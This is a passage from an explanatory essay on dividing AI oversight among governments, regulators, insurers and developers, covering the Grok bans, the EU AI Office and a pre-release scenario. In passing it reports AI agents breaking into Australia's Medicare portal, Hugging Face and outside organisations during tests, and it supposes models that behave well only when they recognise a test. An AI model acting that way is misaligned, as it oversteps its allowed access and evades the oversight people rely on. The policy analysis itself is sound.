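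The bans were faster partly because the governments accepted promises. Indonesia said it would keep checking whether the new measures worked and would block Grok again if they didn't, according to Marketing-Interactive. But in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit images on the platform. Nobody can say how much each ban contributed to xAI's changes, since the company also faced a public outcry and pressure from many governments, and it had introduced its limit on non-paying users before the first ban.

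### Duplicated work, conflicting orders and gaps

When overseers act separately, several may investigate the same conduct. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that X has duties under both British and EU law to deal with illegal content. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Britain's privacy regulator also opened its own investigation. X may have to answer similar questions three times, and each regulator has to find staff who understand Grok.

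These investigations still left a gap in Britain. Ofcom said in February that its investigation excluded xAI and that the law limited its power to investigate illegal images made by standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). Ofcom could examine how the images spread on X but had much less power over xAI, the company that built Grok.

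Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, describe the same mixture of overlaps and gaps in American government. Fifteen federal agencies had a part in food safety, but a 2008 government review found inconsistent oversight that added to the risks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, several federal regulators could supervise the same financial company, while some nonbank companies had no supervision.

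Separate orders can also conflict. In May 2025 an American judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. Many users had asked OpenAI to delete theirs, and European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. OpenAI objected but had to comply until the court ended the requirement a few months later.

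Freeman and Rossi don't conclude that governments should merge all these agencies. Two agencies with the same task may have different strengths. In American competition law, for example, the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, but the Federal Trade Commission cannot. A second agency also protects against the failure of the first. If the agency that regulates offshore drilling neglects its safety checks, a Coast Guard inspector might still notice that a rig is unsafe.

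Several agencies can be harder for an industry to capture than one, but this depends on how they share power. Suppose an industry has an independent 20% chance of capturing each of two agencies. If either agency can block a dangerous AI model on its own, the industry has to capture both, and the chance of that is 4%. If both have to agree to block it, capturing one is enough, and the chance rises to 36%.

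Freeman and Rossi would mostly keep agencies separate but make them consult each other or write some rules together. In a few cases, they think the agencies are meant to be independent of each other. In the United States, one agency writes and enforces workplace safety rules, and a separate commission hears employers' appeals. Likewise, if an AI regulator refuses a developer a licence, a separate body should hear the appeal.

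### Companies that move and rules that weaken

A company may respond to one government's rules by moving. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. After the state cancelled the registration of 16 cars, Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A California permit might not have prevented the accident, but it would have required Uber to report crashes and how often human drivers had to take over.

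Whether moving helps a company avoid a rule depends on what the rule covers. Uber escaped California's rule because it applied to testing on the state's roads, but Uber could not have sold rides in San Francisco from Arizona. Similarly, shipping companies register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, often for lower taxes and lighter rules, but countries can still inspect any ship that enters their ports. A rule about AI products sold in a country is therefore hard to avoid by moving the head office, while a rule about training models is much easier to avoid, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another.

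Governments may weaken their rules to stop companies from leaving, or to keep up with rival countries. Suppose a safety rule costs a country's AI industry $7 billion and prevents $10 billion in expected damage, half of it at home and half in a second country. If the first country acts alone, it pays $7 billion to save itself $5 billion, so it drops the rule. If both countries adopt the same rule, each pays $7 billion and saves $10 billion, $5 billion from each country's rule, so both are better off. If all the damage would happen at home, the first country should keep the rule whatever the second does. This may help explain why governments acted alone so readily against Grok, whose victims included their own citizens. A country that acts alone against the risk of a worldwide pandemic gets a smaller share of the benefit.

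Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments greatly overestimate what they gain by dropping safety rules. Abiri calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and attributes three assumptions to its supporters:

- A country that deregulates will gain a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
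- Safety rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment. Research on environmental rules generally finds only small effects on competitiveness.
- Being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri replies that deregulation also makes it easier for enemies to get tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In terms of the example, Abiri thinks the rule costs much less than $7 billion. If it cost $4 billion, the first country would gain by keeping the rule even if it acted alone.

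Supporters of deregulation can answer some of this. A small gap between countries makes it easier for a rival to overtake, so a delay of a few months could matter more. Environmental rules are also an imperfect guide, because most don't require a company to hold back its best product while a competitor sells a similar one. And if AI abilities spread as fast as Abiri says, a country with strict rules will still face dangerous models from countries without them. Abiri makes a good case that countries gain less than they expect by dropping precautions that place little burden on developers, such as reporting incidents and securing model weights. The case is weaker for long delays, which burden developers far more.

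Fear of falling behind affects politics. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned of losing the AI race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Companies can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI law, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Europe's large market gave OpenAI a strong reason to stay, and a small country would have had less bargaining power.

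### Models that outsiders haven't seen

The governments that blocked ChatGPT and Grok were responding to products that millions of people could use. They could not have blocked a model that existed only inside a company, because they would not have known about it. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal version, so an Australian ban on OpenAI's public products would not have prevented the break-in.

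Most countries also have no authority over the places where developers build their strongest models. Indonesia can block a website at home but can't send inspectors to an office in San Francisco. The United States could inspect most of the leading developers if Congress gave an agency the power, but that agency would still need to know which models exist and when to visit.

A government can learn how much computing power a developer has without the developer's help, because large data centres show up in satellite photographs, use a lot of electricity and need chips from a small number of suppliers. It can't learn from these signs what the developer does with that computing power. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. It could reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, in about 29 days. If the data centre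 is busy all year, its electricity bill won't show whether it spent one of those months training a new model or answering customers' questions, but an inspector who could read its job records might find out in an afternoon.

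## Which parts of oversight to share and which to keep separate

Overseeing AI involves at least five tasks: finding hazards, setting standards, testing models, deciding on releases and punishing breaches. An inspector who discovers an unreported training run, for example, still needs someone to test the model and someone with the power to block its release. Institutions can share some of these tasks and do others separately.

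### Five tasks

Sharing probably helps most with finding hazards. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of noticing a new attack in a given month. If they tell each other what they notice, the chance that all five know about the attack by the end of the month rises to 41%. A report may also reveal how to build a stronger model, or that a rival is ahead. Developers can avoid most of this risk by describing the attack and the defence but leaving out the model.

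Companies can also contribute a lot to safety standards, because they know which precautions work and what they cost. A regulator that ignores them may demand something useless. But companies have a reason to favour rules they already meet, so someone else should choose the final text and explain publicly why they rejected stricter proposals.

Testing needs cooperation too, since outside testers need access to the model and often advice on how to get its best performance. Institutes can save work by sharing test software, but one bug could then make them all miss the same ability. They should still reach their conclusions separately before comparing them.

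For release decisions, sharing information is safer than requiring all reviewers to agree to stop a model. Giving each reviewer a veto catches most dangers, but in the earlier example with three reviewers it blocked more than a quarter of safe models. A compromise is to let any reviewer impose a temporary hold, run more tests, and then have a majority decide. Suppose the extra tests cut each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 5% and false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, and the new errors are unrelated to the old ones. About 1.5% of dangerous models would get through and only 0.2% of safe models would stay blocked, although 27% of safe models would be delayed. These figures depend on the extra tests revealing what the first ones missed, which they might not if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

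Punishment most needs to stay separate. A company that helps choose its own penalty, or a competitor's, has a conflict of interest. Regulators in different countries can share evidence, as long as each can act without the others' consent. Rival developers can also punish each other by ending a joint pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the resulting race also endangers the public.

### Evidence from environmental decisions

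Environmental agencies have shared decisions with companies and residents for decades, so researchers can compare many cases. Ansell and Gash had to give up a statistical comparison of their cases, but Jens Newig and co-authors completed one in *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?* (2023) by scoring 305 published case studies from 22 Western democracies on a common set of questions. Decisions tended to contain stronger environmental standards where participants had more power over the result.

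This is encouraging, but it has several limits. A strong standard on paper doesn't guarantee a cleaner river. Researchers may prefer to write about unusual cases, and an agency may share power mainly when the parties already want similar things. The participants often included residents and environmental groups who would benefit from a strict rule, whereas a committee of AI developers would be more like factories writing the plan for their own river.

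In *Does Collaboration Make Any Difference?* (2015), Tyler Scott examined data on water quality and habitat in American watersheds. Conditions were better where collaborative groups were active, especially where the groups managed the watershed directly instead of only planning or coordinating. The study also compared existing groups, so it can't fully rule out other explanations.

Negotiating the rules themselves has a weaker record. The US Environmental Protection Agency sometimes brings affected parties together to agree on the text of a regulation, partly to save time and avoid lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese found that negotiated rules took almost as long as others. Half of the 12 negotiated rules faced a legal challenge, compared with about a quarter of the agency's rules overall. Philip Harter, who had helped develop the procedure, replied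 that the challenges to negotiated rules were mostly minor. Because there were only 12 negotiated rules, the difference could also partly reflect which subjects the agency chose to negotiate.

### Cooperation first, with penalties behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators should usually begin with persuasion and punish only companies that won't cooperate. They picture a pyramid of responses, with most cases handled at the wide base through advice and persuasion. If that fails, regulators move up through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and suspension of the company's licence, and at the top they revoke it.

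Persuasion costs less than a court case, and a company that expects a fine for every mistake it admits may stop admitting them. But persuasion works much better when the company knows that tougher measures could follow.

Suppose a regulator asks a developer to fix a flaw, which would cost $20 million. If the developer refuses, the regulator may fine it $15 million. If the developer still refuses, the regulator may order the model off the market, which would cost the developer $200 million. The developer's cheapest choice depends on the strongest penalty and on how likely the regulator is to take each next step:

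| Strongest penalty | Chance of each next step | Developer's cheapest choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 80% | Never fix the flaw | $12 million |
| Removal from the market | 50% | Wait, and fix the flaw only after a fine | $17.5 million |
| Removal from the market | 80% | Fix the flaw at once | $20 million |

The threat of removal persuades the developer to fix the flaw eventually, but the developer fixes it at once only if it expects the regulator to carry out the threat after the first refusal. A similar threat helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because the federal regulator could close a plant that ignored the Institute's advice.

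Regular friendly contact can also lead to regulatory capture. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want to include public interest groups, which would see the regulator's information, join the negotiations and have the same right as the regulator to take a company to court. It would be hard to do all of this for AI, because some reports describe how to carry out an attack. A government could give a few outside representatives security clearance, though it might be tempted to choose agreeable ones.

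Starting with persuasion also assumes that the regulator will get a second chance. That assumption is reasonable for late paperwork or sloppy records, but not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic next week. In that case, the regulator needs to start near the top of the pyramid.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act uses much the same approach for general-purpose models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that provide them. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety.

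#### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so a voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can meet them. More than 1,000 interested parties, including model providers, academics and civil society groups, gave input, but thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the other chapters for "overreach". Meta refused to sign because it considered the code too restrictive,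 and no Chinese company signed at first.

Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. The AI Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to explain how their own measures meet the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

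A signature is a weak commitment because a company can withdraw it at any time. But the Act also binds Meta, which didn't sign. This is a major advantage over the White House Accord, under which a company that stays out has no equivalent duty.

The signatories also have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Regular meetings can clear up confusion, but they also give companies a chance to argue for lenient interpretations. The AI Office could reduce this risk by publishing the interpretations it accepts and its reasons.

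#### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission describes technical talks with companies as its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026, it has also had formal powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models:

1. It can demand documents and other information.
2. It can evaluate a model when the information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out its power to request source code and appoint independent experts.
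3. It can request safety measures, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also make a company's promises binding if the company offers them during talks about a systemic risk.
4. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine for breaking the safety rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a request to withdraw it. A company therefore can't lower its maximum penalty by hiding the evidence. For a company with €20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission must let the company respond before imposing a fine, and must take account of any commitments the company made under the code.

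A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. If the office has concerns, it has to notice them and act. It also has limited staff. In July 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

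#### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, who represents AI providers, described the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

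The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents then tested how far the office would go. In July, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in a blog post, and an Anthropic model had reached three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

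OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and made formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

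So far, the office has moved up the pyramid much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but slowly. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, it had not opened a formal investigation. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. If the exemption applies, the AI Office's strongest powers won't cover unreleased models, which are among those that most need watching. But some people involved believe a company can break the Act by failing to assess the risks of its internal research. If they are right, the office will have much more scope to act.

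### Three other ways to divide the work

Other proposals divide oversight differently. Ball would let private bodies certify developers. Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company would require developers to insure against catastrophes (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants new laws and a government that can stop dangerous training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

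| | Private certification | Compulsory insurance | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Certifiers that the government authorises | The insurer | Outside testers, including some inside the company |
| Why developers take part | Protection from some lawsuits | The law requires it | The law requires it |
| Who outside the company can stop a model | Nobody, though a certifier can refuse a certificate | The insurer, by refusing cover | The government |

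#### Private certification

In Ball's proposal, a developer can choose to have a private body check its safety and security. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its model can't sue the developer. The government can authorise several of these bodies, so they can try different methods and compete on cost. Ball thinks they could adapt to new technology faster than a central regulator. They would also examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which would help with incidents such as the Medicare breach.

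The best objection is that developers will choose the easiest certifier. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $40 million a year to a developer, and meeting a certifier's requirements costs $30 million if the certifier is strict and $5 million if it is lax. The developer gains $10 million by choosing the strict certifier and $35 million by choosing the lax one. Factories in Gujarat could similarly choose their auditors, and many auditors reported pollution far below the actual levels.

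Ball replies that the government would oversee the certifiers and that the scheme would include safeguards against a race to the bottom. If the government withdrew authorisation from a lax certifier, that certifier's customers would presumably lose their protection too, so they would have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. This is a good answer if the government can recognise a lax certifier before a disaster. To do that, it would need some technical experts of its own and the power to repeat a sample of the tests.

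#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can reduce safety because an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer wants to avoid paying claims, so it may inspect the company, charge more for risky behaviour or refuse cover. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophic accidents. Developers already lose customers to competitors if their products often fail, but a developer may give too little attention to a rare disaster that could bankrupt it anyway. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own private insurer.

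A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to police each other. Suppose five developers share the cost of claims equally, and one takes a shortcut that adds a 1% annual chance of a $50 billion claim. The shortcut adds $500 million a year to expected claims, of which the other four pay $400 million. They would want the mutual to inspect the fifth developer and raise its premium. American nuclear companies already share costs in a similar way. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all reactors may have to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor.

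But nobody knows how to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Insurers have decades of data on car crashes, but an AI disaster could be a new kind of event. If premiums are too low, developers get cheap protection and still take the risk. Trout considers this objection and looks at how insurers have priced risks from nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. Even without an accurate price, an insurer can do some good. It may not know whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%, but it can still refuse to insure a company that leaves its model weights poorly protected.

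The reply works better for known precautions than for dangers nobody understands. A mutual insurer can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so its members would still ignore much of the potential harm. If the leading developers own the only insurer, they could keep a new competitor out by refusing to cover it. The government would need to review refusals, and perhaps provide temporary cover in the meantime.

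#### Amodei's plan

Amodei's November 2026 plan would require developers to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and admit evaluators into the company. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block the deployment of dangerous models, and the November plan would extend that power to risky training.

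The plan leaves punishment and the final decision with public authorities, and the wait could act as a common rule on pace, like the one in Gan's model. But the plan needs support in Congress, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic can afford lawyers, auditors and testing staff that a new competitor can't, and it has a strong position to protect. Dave Karpf, who wants regulation, thinks the leading company shouldn't set the pace for everyone else (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Both are suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but Karpf objects to an industry governing itself, so his argument supports a stronger role for government.

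The best reply is to examine how each rule would affect competitors. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of another developer, and both have to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successor. The wait by itself would leave Anthropic's lead over that rival unchanged. Detailed testing rules deserve more suspicion, because they could cost a small company almost as much as a large one. Congress could exempt developers below a high spending threshold and let people outside the leading companies write the details.

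Rivals supported Amodei's September call, which makes it less likely that pacing would favour only Anthropic, though pacing might still favour all the current leaders. A rule can also be good for the public even if it benefits the company that proposed it. Sacks's charge is a good reason to keep Anthropic out of the final drafting, but it does little to justify rejecting outside testing.

### Two weeks before a release

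Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March. On 1 March, its testers discover that the model can, without help from a skilled person, break into the software many hospitals use to control their equipment.

In a purely collaborative regime, developers and a public testing institute have promised to warn each other and delay dangerous models, but no law backs the promises. The developer tells the institute on 2 March. An intermediary describes the weakness to the companies that make the hospital software, and they start repairing it on 4 March. The other developers also hear about the danger. On 9 March, the institute confirms the finding and recommends a delay, but it can't order one. If a rival outside the agreement is about to launch a similar model, the developer may release its model anyway.

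In a purely independent regime, a regulator can inspect developers, demand documents and ban models, but it receives no regular reports or promises. It inspects each company on four random days a year, so the chance that at least one visit falls within these two weeks is about 14%. If no visit does and no employee reports the finding, the regulator probably learns about the danger after the release, perhaps when hospitals come under attack. A ban would then come too late for any copies people had already downloaded.

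A combined regime legally requires developers to run certain tests and report dangerous results within 72 hours. The regulator learns of the finding by 4 March and puts the release on hold the next day. Two teams test the model separately, while an intermediary gives the software companies what they need to fix the weakness. Rival developers receive only the information they need for defence. The same hold applies to any of their models that shows a similar ability.

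| | Purely collaborative | Purely independent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the first public body learns of the danger | 2 March | Probably after 15 March | By 4 March |
| When software companies can start repairs | 4 March | Probably after the release | About 6 March |
| What rival developers learn | That the model has a dangerous ability | Nothing before the release | How to defend against the attack |
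| Who can stop the release | The developer | The developer, or the regulator if it finds out in time | The developer or the regulator |

Under the collaborative regime, the software companies get the warning slightly earlier, because the developer shares the finding before it is required to. A good combined regime could keep a voluntary channel for such warnings. The main advantage of a combined regime is that the developer can no longer decide alone what happens after the warning.

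The combined regime can still fail if the developer hides a bad result, so whistleblowers and repeat tests are important. If the tests can't detect the ability, all three regimes let the model through.

The rule for missed deadlines matters too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the American testing institute, CAISI, must evaluate a model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway. A busy institute could therefore let the hospital attack through by running out of time. It would be safer to extend the hold automatically when tests are unfinished, and let the developer ask a court to set a final date if the regulator keeps delaying.
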